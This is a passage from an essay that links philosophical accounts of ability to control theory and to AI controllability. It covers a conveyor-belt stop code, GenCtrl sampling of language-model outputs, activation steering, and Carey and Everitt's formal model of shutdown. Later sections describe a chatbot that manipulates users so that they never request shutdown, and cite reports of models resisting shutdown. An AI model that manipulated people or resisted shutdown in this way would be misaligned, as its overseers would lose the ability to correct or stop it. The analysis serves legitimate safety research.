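This also handles the case of the unconscious operator. Jaster requires that there be some situations in which the operator intends to stop the belt, and there are none if we hold the unconsciousness fixed.

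The success view can also rank abilities, which the simple conditional cannot do. Jaster imagines two weather forecasters, one whose method is right for 99% of weather patterns and another whose method is right for only 55%. On a day when both would get the forecast right, the conditional is true of both, so it can't be used to rank them. Likewise, at normal load the conditional is true of operators in both standard and strict mode, though anyone would prefer one mode to the other.

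### Some available action

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan keep the conditional but change what the person tries to do. They call their subject agentive modals, meaning words such as "can" and "is able to" when we use them to talk about what an agent can do, together with phrases like "cannot but". Their definition is:

An agent S can φ if and only if there is some practically available action A such that, if S tried to do A, S would φ.

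The action A need not be the same as φ. John can get to the basement because he would get there if he tried to press a particular button. David can breathe normally by trying to do something else, such as writing a paper. Operators at the mislabelled console can stop the belt because they would stop it if they tried to press the button marked "start".

Almost everything now depends on which actions are practically available. According to Mandelkern and colleagues, these are typically the actions that the person could reasonably decide on as a way of doing φ, or of not doing it. Lehrer's phobic could not reasonably decide to take the candy, so he cannot take it. Earlier decisions can also make an action unavailable. John turns down dinner with "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie", and this sounds true, although he would get to dinner if he tried. It stops sounding true once his friend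 answers that of course he can, he just has to skip the movie. An operator who says "We can't stop the line now, the truck leaves at noon" is also reporting a decision. A manager can easily reverse it, but that would not help if the stop button were dead.

A reasonable decision also requires knowledge, which makes the account relevant to the belt's code. Mandelkern and colleagues use Timothy Williamson's example of Lizzie, who is in a plane that is falling fast. One of 100 buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, but she does not know which is which. If the crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and she answers "I can!", they will rightly blame her when they learn that she does not know which button to press. Yet someone who knows that it is the seventh button could truthfully say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, since she only has to press that button.

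Their explanation is that an action is available only if the person knows, given some description of the situation, that it is a way to reach the goal. Pressing the seventh button is available to Lizzie if the description contains all the relevant facts, but not if it contains only what she knows. In the seminar notes *Week 3*, Mandelkern (2024) gets the same two readings from two lists of options. Someone facing 100 buttons, one of which disarms a bomb, may have the options "push 1, push 2, … push 100, don't push", one of which is certain to work. Or they may have the options "disarm the bomb" and "don't disarm it", in which case trying to disarm it will most likely fail.

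On a busy day in standard mode, operators can therefore stop the belt in the objective sense but, unless they guess well, not in the subjective sense. People easily shift between the two senses. Operators can type each of the 10,000 codes, from 0000 on. One of these is the working code, so they can type the working code, and so they can stop the belt. Mandelkern and colleagues think that an argument of this kind does push us to withdraw the claim that the person can't do it, but an auditor should not accept it as evidence of a working stop control.

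### What the repair takes for granted

Kearl and Wallace argue in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that the repaired account fails on its subjective reading and assumes too much on its objective one. Their counterexample to the subjective reading is Mari, who has the phobia of red candy but whose therapist has misled her into thinking she does not. As far as she knows, reaching for the candy is a good way to get it, and it would be reasonable for her to decide to do so. The action therefore counts as available to her, and she succeeds in the nearest situation in which she tries, but she cannot try. An operator who would freeze in a real emergency but has only taken part in calm drills could be in Mari's position without anyone knowing it.

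The objective reading avoids this, because the phobia is among the facts. But they argue that the account then assumes that the person can try the available actions. A golfer who can make a shot by aiming to the right of a tree must be able to aim there, and the account does not explain what that ability consists in. It explains complicated abilities through basic ones, which are abilities to do things directly, like raising an arm.

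Kearl and Wallace make the same complaint about David Lewis's posthumously published notes on ability. On Lewis's account, S can φ if doing some basic action would amount to φ-ing and there is no obstacle to that action. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action even if things were a little different. Ignorance of the belt's code is arguably an obstacle, since an operator who doesn't know the code still wouldn't type 7391 if the day had gone slightly differently. That seems to favour Lewis's account, but it still starts from basic actions and doesn't say what makes an agent able to perform them.

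Mandelkern and colleagues have a reply, since they say they aim to elucidate and not to give a reductive analysis. Kearl and Wallace accept that someone who only wants to know when sentences with "can" are true may take basic abilities as given. They object instead to the hope, which goes back to Hume, of explaining all ability by conditionals and so settling the dispute about free will.

In practice, the objection is not a serious problem for operators, because an account that starts from pressing buttons and typing digits, and works out what follows, covers most of what they need. But the objection does show that such an account is incomplete. Somebody also has to check that there is a person at the console who is awake, trained and able to act under pressure, because studying the belt won't establish this.

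### Lucky guesses

An operator who guesses a code at random on a busy day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the belt. Whether they are able to stop it is less clear. Many philosophers hold that ability requires control, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Anthony Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and was right half the time. He argued that even when he guessed right, he wasn't able to spell the word.

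Mandelkern and colleagues had also connected ability with control, but Mandelkern (2023) argues against this in *Chance, Ability, and Control*. Susie, a small child, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It is natural to say that the chance she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, since we know that she has no control over where the dart lands. The chance that she will be able to hit it also differs from the chance that she will hit it. If there is only a 50% chance that she will throw, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%. Mandelkern concludes that success is enough for ability, however lucky it is.

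By this reasoning, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the guessing operator can stop the belt. If the operator is deterministic too, it may already be settled which code they would type if they tried. Only operators who would happen to type 7391 can then stop the belt, even though they know no more than the others.

To have control, an operator must succeed because of something they know. If Mandelkern is right about the English word "able", as he may well be, then being able to do something on a particular occasion is not enough for control. Nobody would put the lucky guesser in charge of the belt just for having guessed correctly.

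### Knowing an action that works

A burglar, for example, can physically make any sequence of turns on a safe's dial, including the one that opens it. But the burglar cannot open the safe in the sense that matters to its owner, because they do not know which sequence that is.

Logicians express this by the order of two quantifiers, "for every" and "there is". Let K be the set of situations that an operator cannot rule out. On a busy day in standard mode, K has 10,000 members, one for each code that might be the working one. Let a be an action, and let works(a, w) mean that a stops the belt in situation w. Then compare:

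- **Some action would work:** ∀w ∈ K ∃a works(a, w). For every situation in K, there is an action that stops the belt.
- **The operator knows an action that works:** ∃a ∀w ∈ K works(a, w). There is one action that stops the belt in every situation in K.

The statement beginning "for every situation" is true, because whichever code is right, typing it and pressing stop would work. Operators may even know this. The statement beginning "there is one action" is false, because each code fails in 9,999 of the 10,000 situations, and pressing stop alone fails in all of them.

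The same distinction appears in logics of strategic ability, which describe what players can bring about over time whatever the other players do. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced. A strategy in this logic is a rule that gives a player's action for every situation. If players always know which situation they are in, "type whichever code works" is a valid strategy, and operators who follow it will stop the belt. Versions of the logic for players with imperfect information exclude that strategy by allowing only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in all situations that the player cannot tell apart.

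A strategy can be uniform and still succeed only by luck. "Always type 7391" prescribes the same action in every situation, and it happens to work. To exclude it, we have to require that the strategy succeed in every situation the player cannot rule out, not just the actual one. Logics of knowing how include this requirement. In Yanjing Wang's, for example, a person knows how to achieve a goal only if there is a single plan that they can carry out from every relevant starting situation and that always achieves the goal.

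An operator doesn't need to know the action under its official name. Jaster describes a guitarist, Klaus, who plays a C minor chord whenever he likes but thinks of it as "the cool chord" and would play D minor if asked for C minor. He still has full control over the chord. Similarly, an operator who knows that entering the number on the maintenance sticker stops the belt can stop it, even if they have never heard of an override code. But knowing the code is not enough if the operator can't enter it, for example because both their arms are in plaster.

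### Time and knowledge together

Suppose the operator can keep trying codes, at three seconds each, instead of having only one attempt. Then pressing stop with 0000, then with 0001, and so on until the belt stops is a plan that works in every situation in K. It takes at most 8 hours and 20 minutes, and a little over four hours on average. In ten minutes, the operator can try 200 codes, which is enough in only 2% of the situations. So whether operators can stop the belt depends on the deadline. It also depends on mistakes doing little harm, which is true for the belt but was not for Lizzie.

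Operators have a much better plan the evening before, which is to choose the strict setting overnight and press stop the next day whenever they need to. This works for any load and any code, so they do not have to find out what those are. By the next morning it is too late to choose the strict setting. If they left the belt in standard mode and the load turns out to be high, they are back to guessing, even though their training, their console and the belt's program have not changed overnight.

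An exact claim about operators' ability therefore needs two times and a state of knowledge. Operators with knowledge K can, at time t, bring about φ by time t′ if there is a plan, using only actions open to them from t onwards, that leads to φ by t′ in every situation in K. For the belt on a day that turns out to be busy:

| When they start | What they know about the code | Time allowed | Is there a plan they know will work? |
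| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The evening before | Nothing | Until the next day | Yes: choose strict, then press stop |
| That day, in standard mode | Nothing | One attempt | No: a guess works 1 time in 10,000 |
| That day, in standard mode | Nothing | 8 hours 20 minutes | Yes: try every code in turn |
| That day, in standard mode | It is 7391 | One attempt | Yes: press stop and type 7391 |

K has to contain the situation the operators are really in, or the definition would count confident mistakes as abilities. Suppose operators have never read the belt's rule and have only the log, in which pressing stop worked 40 times out of 40. They believe that pressing stop always works, and it does in every situation they think possible, but it will fail on a busy day. They are worse off than colleagues who know they lack the code and so have a reason to choose the strict setting the night before.

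## Reachable and controllable outputs

Operators who do not know the conveyor belt's code cannot count on stopping it on a busy day, even though one of the 10,000 codes would work. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, bases its basic definitions on which outputs some sequence of inputs would produce, whether or not operators know which sequence to use. This makes the definitions fairly easy to apply to a large AI model, because researchers can try thousands of inputs and record the outputs.

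### States and control inputs

The state of a system is everything about its present condition that affects what it does next. A control input is an input that the operator may choose, and a disturbance is one that the operator has to put up with. Without disturbances, a deterministic system follows two equations:

- **State:** z(t+1) = F(z(t), u(t))
- **Output:** y(t) = h(z(t))

Here u(t) is the control input at step t, and h picks out the feature of the state that matters to the operator. An output is reachable from a starting state z(0) if some sequence of permitted control inputs produces it. The reachable set contains all such outputs. A set of outputs is controllable if every output in it is reachable from every starting state. (Reachability is close to McCarthy and Hayes's "can", which also needs only one sequence of signals that works from one starting situation.)

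Suppose a bakery has two ovens and a single dial that sends the same heat to both. Let a and b be their temperatures in degrees above the room's. At each step, one oven keeps half of its heat and the other, which has better insulation, keeps 80%:

- a(t+1) = 0.5a(t) + u(t)
- b(t+1) = 0.8b(t) + u(t)

A single dial can control both temperatures. If both ovens start cold, then after two steps a = 0.5u(0) + u(1) and b = 0.8u(0) + u(1). To get a = 10 and b = 13, the baker solves these equations and finds u(0) = 10 and u(1) = 5.

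The engineer Rudolf Kalman's rank test shows whether this works for every target and every starting state. Write A for the matrix of numbers that multiply the old temperatures and B for the column of numbers that multiply the dial. After two steps, the state is

z(2) = A²z(0) + AB·u(0) + B·u(1).

The baker can't change the term A²z(0), which is heat left over from the start, but can add any multiples of the columns B and AB to it. If neither column is a multiple of the other, sums of their multiples cover the whole plane, so the baker can reach every pair of temperatures. For the two ovens, B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.8). The matrix with these columns has determinant 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, which is not zero, so it has rank 2 and the ovens pass the rank test.

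Now replace the well-insulated oven with a copy of the other one. B is still (1, 1), but AB becomes (0.5, 0.5), the determinant is zero and the rank is 1. The ovens fail the test. Whatever the baker does with the dial, the difference between the temperatures halves at each step, and ovens that start equal stay equal forever. The baker can still bring either oven to any temperature, just not both to temperatures of their own. (For a system with n state variables, the test uses the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B and requires rank n.)

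The rank test is seriously limited because it lets u be any number. To reach a = 10 and b = 4 from cold, the equations give u(0) = −20 and u(1) = 20, so the baker has to cool both ovens first. If the dial can only heat, this target is unreachable, because both ovens get the same heat and b keeps more of it, so b can't end up cooler than a. Whether a system is controllable therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, much as whether something had an ability depended on where McCarthy and Hayes cut the system.

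### Reaching a state and holding it

The baker can reach a = 10 and b = 13 but cannot stay there. At the next step the ovens will be at 5 + u and 10.4 + u, so keeping a at 10 would take u = 5 and keeping b at 13 would take u = 2.6. With a constant dial setting u, the ovens settle at a = 2u and b = 5u, and these are the only pairs the baker can hold. For example, setting the dial to 2 holds them at 4 and 10.

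Disturbances make outputs even harder to hold. Suppose a draught starts to take one degree from the second oven at every step. If the baker leaves the dial at 2, that oven sinks from 10 to 5. If a controller measures the temperature and adds 0.3 degrees of heat for each degree of shortfall, the oven settles at 8. Engineers call this proportional control. It leaves a permanent error here because the controller adds extra heat only while there is a shortfall. Engineers commonly remove the error with an integral term, which adds up past shortfalls and keeps turning the dial until no shortfall remains. The second oven then returns to 10 with the dial at 3, but the first oven rises from 4 to 6, so with one dial the baker can keep either oven at its original temperature but not both.

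Unlike the baker's ovens, some deterministic systems don't settle down when left alone. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a rule that turns each number x into rx(1 − x). With r = 3.7825, the number 0.736 (to three decimal places) maps to itself, so a sequence that starts exactly there stays there. But any small deviation grows, and the numbers soon become chaotic. At step 50, they switched on a controller that made small changes to r whenever x was between 0.725 and 0.745. It held x close to the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the instability returned immediately.

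Similarly, an operator may get an AI system to behave as desired in one reply but be unable to keep it behaving that way over a long conversation.

### Variety and information

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave a well-known answer to how much a controller needs to hold a system steady. He counted the distinct possibilities and called their number "variety". The Cybernetics Society quotes his 1956 summary of the law of requisite variety: "only variety can destroy variety".

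Imagine a room whose temperature is the temperature outdoors plus whatever a heater adds. The heater is either off or adds 5 degrees:

| Outdoors | Room with heater off | Room with heater on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 5° | 10° |
| 10° | 10° | 15° |
| 15° | 15° | 20° |
| 20° | 20° | 25° |

With a heater that is either off or adds 5°, an operator cannot keep the room at the same temperature every day when the weather varies between 5°, 10°, 15° and 20°. The best they can do is limit the room to two temperatures, for example 10° and 20°, by turning the heater on at 5° and 15° and leaving it off at 10° and 20°. Each heater setting produces a different room temperature in each kind of weather, so with two settings, one room temperature can cover at most two kinds of weather. In general, if each response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, the number of outcomes is at least the number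 of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With four heater settings that add 0°, 5°, 10° and 15°, the operator could keep the room at 20° every day.

This reasoning requires that no single response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Thick walls break that condition, since they narrow the range of room temperatures without any response. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes this objection with the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with a complex environment. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology that may lead designers of controllers to miss options. Dewhurst seems right about the law's status, but a tautology can still help someone count the responses they need. The warning about missed options matters most for off switches.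 In strict mode, pressing the belt's stop button gives the same outcome at any load and with any code, so one response deals with every disturbance. A designer who took Ashby's slogan literally might have built a more elaborate control.

Touchette and Lloyd replaced counting with probabilities. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely states and 0 for a known state. For a deterministic system, the probabilities can represent an operator's incomplete knowledge of the system's initial state.

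Their bound, which Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, first published, compares a controller that observes the system (closed-loop) with one that acts blindly (open-loop):

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy. I is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's, or the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit learned therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction in entropy that the controller could achieve by acting blindly.

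In one example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and a controller can only leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, flipping blindly leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller that observes the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0. This controller gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gathers only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. A controller with a "reset to 0" action can remove all the uncertainty without observing the state.

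The longer paper makes clear that ΔH_open has to be the largest entropy reduction that a blind action achieves from any distribution of starting states, not just the actual one. Suppose a part is equally likely to be in any of four slots, numbered 0 to 3. One action moves the part to slot 0 if it is in slot 1 and otherwise leaves it in place. Another moves it from slot 2 or 3 to slot 0, from slot 0 to slot 2, and from slot 1 to slot 3. Used blindly, either action reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that learns only whether the part is in the first two slots or the last two can pick the action that brings it to slot 0, which removes all 2 bits. The bound is the controller's one bit of information plus ΔH_open, so it would be only 1.5 bits if ΔH_open were the half-bit reduction from the actual distribution. But if the part is equally likely to be in slot 0 or 1, the first action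 removes a whole bit blindly, and using that value for ΔH_open gives a bound of 2 bits.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended this result to more general convex cost functions. The paper also applies a related theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that reducing uncertainty isn't enough for control. A belt that never stops has an entropy of zero, even when its operators want it to stop.

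### Dialogue as a control process

Kalman's test needs the matrices A and B, and nobody has equivalents for a language model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box and estimates its reachable outputs by sampling.

In this framework, each step is one turn of a dialogue. The starting state is the text that opens the conversation, and later states are the model's replies. The control inputs are the user's prompts, though the definitions would allow anything else someone can adjust. The output is a measurement of the reply, such as its length or a score for how formal it is. Reachable and controllable then have their standard definitions.

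A deterministic model gives one reply to each prompt, so a finite list of prompts can produce only finitely many scores. For example, a formality score of 0.34 may be reachable when exactly one third is not. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any score within a set tolerance of the target (0.1 in their experiments) and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into N = 10 bins.

To estimate what is reachable from one opening, they draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and record which bins the replies fall into. Their first theorem gives the number of samples, m. If a bin comes up with probability at least p, then all m samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, one needs

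m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p),

and m must also be at least N. For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 103.3, so 104 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Cheng and colleagues checked this on the model Gemma3-4B, with 10,000 replies standing in for the true distribution. In 200 repetitions, 104 samples met the target, and about 40 would have done so.

Controllability concerns all openings, so the second theorem gives the number of openings to sample, k. It allows a few exceptions: a bin belongs to the α-controllable set if it comes up with probability at least p from a share of at least 1 − α of openings. The estimate is whatever all k sampled reachable sets have in common. A bin that falls short of that share survives k openings with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, which leads to

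k ≥ ln(ε·δ_C) / ln(1 − α).

Here ε limits the error from bins that wrongly survive, and δ_C is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. For ε = 0.05, δ_C = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 56.9, so 57 openings are enough.

Running 57 × 104 = 5,928 dialogues guarantees only about 5% confidence in the final answer. Each of the 57 reachable sets has its own 5% chance of being incomplete, and the theorem multiplies all the confidences together, which gives 0.95⁵⁸. One way to get 95% overall is to use 61 openings with 204 samples each, or 12,444 dialogues. Cheng and colleagues' software automatically searches for the combination that needs the fewest dialogues.

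The estimate may still be somewhat too large. In the proof, a sampled reachable set counts as accurate once it contains every bin with probability at least p, but 204 samples will almost always also include a bin with a probability of 4%. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know what a deterministic model can produce at all, because the model did produce an output in that bin.

### Results for language and image models

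In the main experiment, language models had to write a story with a target formality score, chosen at random between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each reply. If a reply missed the target, the next prompt included the target score, the measured score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. This continued for up to five turns. The openings came from another language model and were unrelated to formality. The models always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding), which made them deterministic in principle.

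Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. Five examples of stories with their scores helped a lot. "Coverage" is the share of the requested range that lies in the controllable set:

| Task, with five examples | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Below 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
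| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below 0.8 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 |
| An even or an odd number | Below 1.0 | 1.0 | Below 1.0 |

How controllable a model will be on a given task is hard to predict. Gemma3-4B did best on word length but was not fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number. Qwen3-4B was fully controllable on the even-or-odd task but covered only 7% of the word lengths, often producing stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

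Feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the target either. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality and scored 12.27%, then 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it scored 99.72%, was told that this was too formal, and then scored between 99.62% and 99.64%. Its fifth answer was identical to its second. The scores for the 96.31% request are all within the tolerance of 0.1, so they do not count against the model's coverage. The baker's integral controller, however, would have kept adjusting until the error was gone.

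Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on formality, giving them no examples. Coverage rose with model size throughout, but the match between requested and actual formality improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. All these models are small by current standards. The trend suggests that leading models would have better coverage, but they would not necessarily be well calibrated.

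The difference between controllability and calibration, the match between what someone requests and what they get, is clearest in the image tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, for 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. For the best generator, FLUX-s, the correlation between the requested and produced numbers was above 0.9, but the median error for a kind of object was 3.52 objects. These runs all began from an empty context, so we cannot tell from them whether the result depends on the opening. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, could produce the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1, so requesting a particular saturation was almost useless as a way of getting it.

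SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it wasn't controllable on that task. A high average success rate can hide a minority of openings from which the model hardly ever produces one of the two answers.

The guarantees apply only to the chosen distribution of prompts, openings and way of measuring. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the formality values they requested. Their finding that no model was fully controllable without examples is therefore limited to their prompt template, and a better prompt might produce the values that the template could not. When they repeated the language tasks with random sampling of tokens, the broad trends stayed the same, but the outputs were more spread out and matched the requests less well.

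### Steering a model from the inside

Prompts are only one kind of control input. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, also describe editing a model's parameters and intervening on its activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes on the way from text to text. In activation steering, an operator adds something to these numbers while the model runs:

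new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

Researchers typically get the steering vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. A prompt affects later tokens because the model refers back to it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that steering can work the same way, but that steering that continues during the reply also changes each new token's activations directly.

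*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several popular steering methods are proportional controllers, with the model's layers serving as time steps. Like the baker's proportional control, they therefore leave a persistent error when a disturbance persists. Nguyen and colleagues added an integral term to remove this error and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, to limit overshooting.

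On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, the method reduced the share of replies that an automatic classifier rated toxic from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.3 and from 65.3 to 64.5. Most of the improvement comes from steering itself, since the best earlier method had already reached 0.68% and 1.21%. Results varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between runs, so the advantage of the extra terms is less certain than the benefit of steering.

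*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely moves a model's activations to values that no prompt could produce. A prompt might still produce the same text, because many different activations lead to the same next token. Even so, the result means that tests with prompts may miss what someone with access to the activations could do, and that success with steering is poor evidence that an outsider who can only enter prompts could do the same.

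### What reachability leaves out

If the ovens pass Kalman's test, an operator can find the right dial settings by solving two equations. In other systems, the right input can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it. Cheng and colleagues say that they study what is possible and leave the choice of inputs to later work.

The conveyor belt shows how wide this gap can be. In standard mode, both outputs are reachable at either load, so the set {stops, keeps running} is controllable, with full coverage. But at high load, an operator who enters random codes needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of at least one stop, since the number of trials n must satisfy 1 − 0.9999ⁿ ≥ 0.95. At three seconds each, that takes 25 hours, three times as long as working through the codes in order.

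Sampling could also lead testers to the opposite conclusion. With two possible outputs, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the first GenCtrl theorem requires 72 samples. If testers entered 72 random codes at high load, there would be a more than 99% chance that they would see no stop. They could correctly conclude that a random code has a probability below 5% of producing a stop, but they would be wrong to conclude that a stop is unreachable, because entering the code from the maintenance sticker would have produced one.

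The definition also doesn't specify who supplies the input. A language model in a customer-service system receives text from its operator, from customers and from any webpages it reads. If Cheng and colleagues' method shows that user prompts can bring the model to any output from any opening, users have extensive control over the model, which may weaken the operator's control. Steering usually requires access to the model's internals, so it lets a developer reach more outputs but doesn't help a customer who has only a chat window. Anyone who calls a system controllable should therefore specify whose inputs they mean and what they assume about everyone else's.

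The definition also doesn't separate outputs that operators want from those they fear. A model that can produce any degree of toxicity on request has better coverage than one that can only be polite. Operators would usually prefer harmful outputs to be unreachable, at least through inputs that strangers can supply. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, which reduces the number of samples needed, but that number still grows as unsafe outputs get rarer. To have 95% confidence of catching unsafe outputs that occur for one prompt in a thousand, their theorem requires about 3,700 samples. For one in a million, it requires about 3.7 million. An attacker may need far fewer tries, because they can search for a prompt that works and don't have to sample from the testers' distribution.

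## Obedience, vigilance and non-obstruction

A definition based on reachability does not cover whether operators ask for the right output or whether the system influences what they ask for. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) includes both in the fullest formal account so far of control over shutdown.

The shutdown problem is how to build an AI system that people can turn off, even if staying on would help it achieve its goal. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when they do. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown.

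### Corrigibility

The shutdown problem comes from a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues. In the passage that Carey and Everitt quote, a corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the fault
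- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

This list is sensible but hard to test. Whether a system "attempts" to deceive someone depends on its intentions, and there is no agreed way to determine the intentions of a neural network. Carey and Everitt therefore replaced the list with conditions on the system's behavior and its consequences. Testers can apply these conditions without access to the system's internals or assumptions about how it works.

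### From the system's first decision to the outcome

Their model is a chain of five variables, in which each one can influence the next:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- **D₁** is whatever the system does before the human decides whether to intervene, such as what it tells them.
- **H** is the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- **D₂** is the system's response to the request.
- **S** is whether the system has shut down, along with any other agents it created. S = 0 means that it has.
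- **U** is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as a neutral level.

The system's response and the shutdown itself are separate variables because either can happen without the other. A system may decide to obey but be unable to, because copies it made earlier keep running. Or the human may cut the power, which makes S = 0 whatever the system decides. The chain has only one request, but it can also describe a longer interaction, with D₁ at any moment standing for everything the system has done so far.

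In this model, the system's policy is a deterministic rule that gives one action for each possible observation. Any randomness comes from other variables, such as what the human wants.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

**Obedience** means that the system shuts down whenever someone requests it:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

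Without obedience, the human can ask at exactly the right moment and get nothing for it.

**Vigilance** means that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the system continue is expected to be worse:

if E[U | information] < E[U_{S=0} | information], then H = 0

Here U_{S=0} is how good the outcome would be if the system were shut down. A system could obey every shutdown request and still do harm by misleading the human so that they never make one. The condition therefore applies to the human's behavior, but the system's policy has to ensure that it holds. The expected values are the true ones given what the human can see, regardless of what the human believes. A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant but won't get much use from the system.

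**Caution** means that shutting the system down would leave the human no worse off than the neutral level:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Suppose the conveyor belt's computer has gradually taken over the cooling of a cold store next door. The computer now costs its owners 10 a day in wasted power, but turning it off would spoil stock worth 50. A vigilant operator has no reason to press stop, since losing 10 is better than losing 50. Caution rules out cases like this, where the computer is obedient and the operator is vigilant but the owners would have been better off without the computer.

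Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human does at least as well as the neutral level, on average. The proof is short. Consider each thing that the human might see before deciding. If they request shutdown, obedience ensures that the system shuts down, so U is the same as U_{S=0}. If they let the system continue, vigilance ensures that its expected U is at least as high as the expected U_{S=0}. Averaging over everything the human might see gives

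E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the second step is caution.

### Respecting users and manipulating them

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the full equations for the chatbot. Half of users value the conversation (L = 1) and half would rather it ended (L = 0). If the chatbot doesn't manipulate users, they ask for what they want, so H = L. If it does, they ask for the opposite, so H = 1 − L. The chatbot then either obeys the request or does the opposite. Continuing is worth 1 to users who value the conversation and −1 to the others, and shutdown is worth 0 to everyone.

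| Policy | Users who value the chat | Users who don't | Average U | Obedient? | User vigilant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect and obey | Continues: 1 | Shuts down: 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | Shuts down: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Respect and invert | Shuts down: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate and invert | Continues: 1 | Shuts down: 0 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

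The policies "respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert" give every user the same payoff. The manipulative chatbot makes people ask for the wrong thing, works out what they wanted, and does that. But under the intervention do(H = 0), the respectful chatbot always shuts down and the manipulative one never does.

A manipulated user can count as vigilant. The user dislikes the conversation but has been manipulated into letting it continue, and the chatbot does the opposite and shuts down. The definition doesn't require the user to request shutdown here, because no harm follows from the missing request. Vigilance is therefore not a general test for manipulation. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable system could also influence people's moods, preferences, or instructions about things other than shutdown, provided that it did enough good to make up for it. Their example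 is a system that cures cancer while persuading people to give it more computing power.

A good average result is weak evidence of control. Nobody can turn off a chatbot that never shuts down, yet its average result is 0, which meets the neutral level. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves in a similar model that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a system that accepts every correction can still do harm on average, and one that accepts none can do good on average.

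### Requests that nobody makes

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience, which they call obedience on distribution:

P(H = 0 and S ≠ 0) = 0

This requires only that the system never ignores a request that people actually make. Full obedience uses the intervention do(H = 0), which adds a request to every situation the system may face, including situations where nobody would have made one.

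The conveyor belt's log contains no disobedience, since operators pressed stop only at normal load. But in standard mode,

P(stop | do(press stop), no code) = 0.9,

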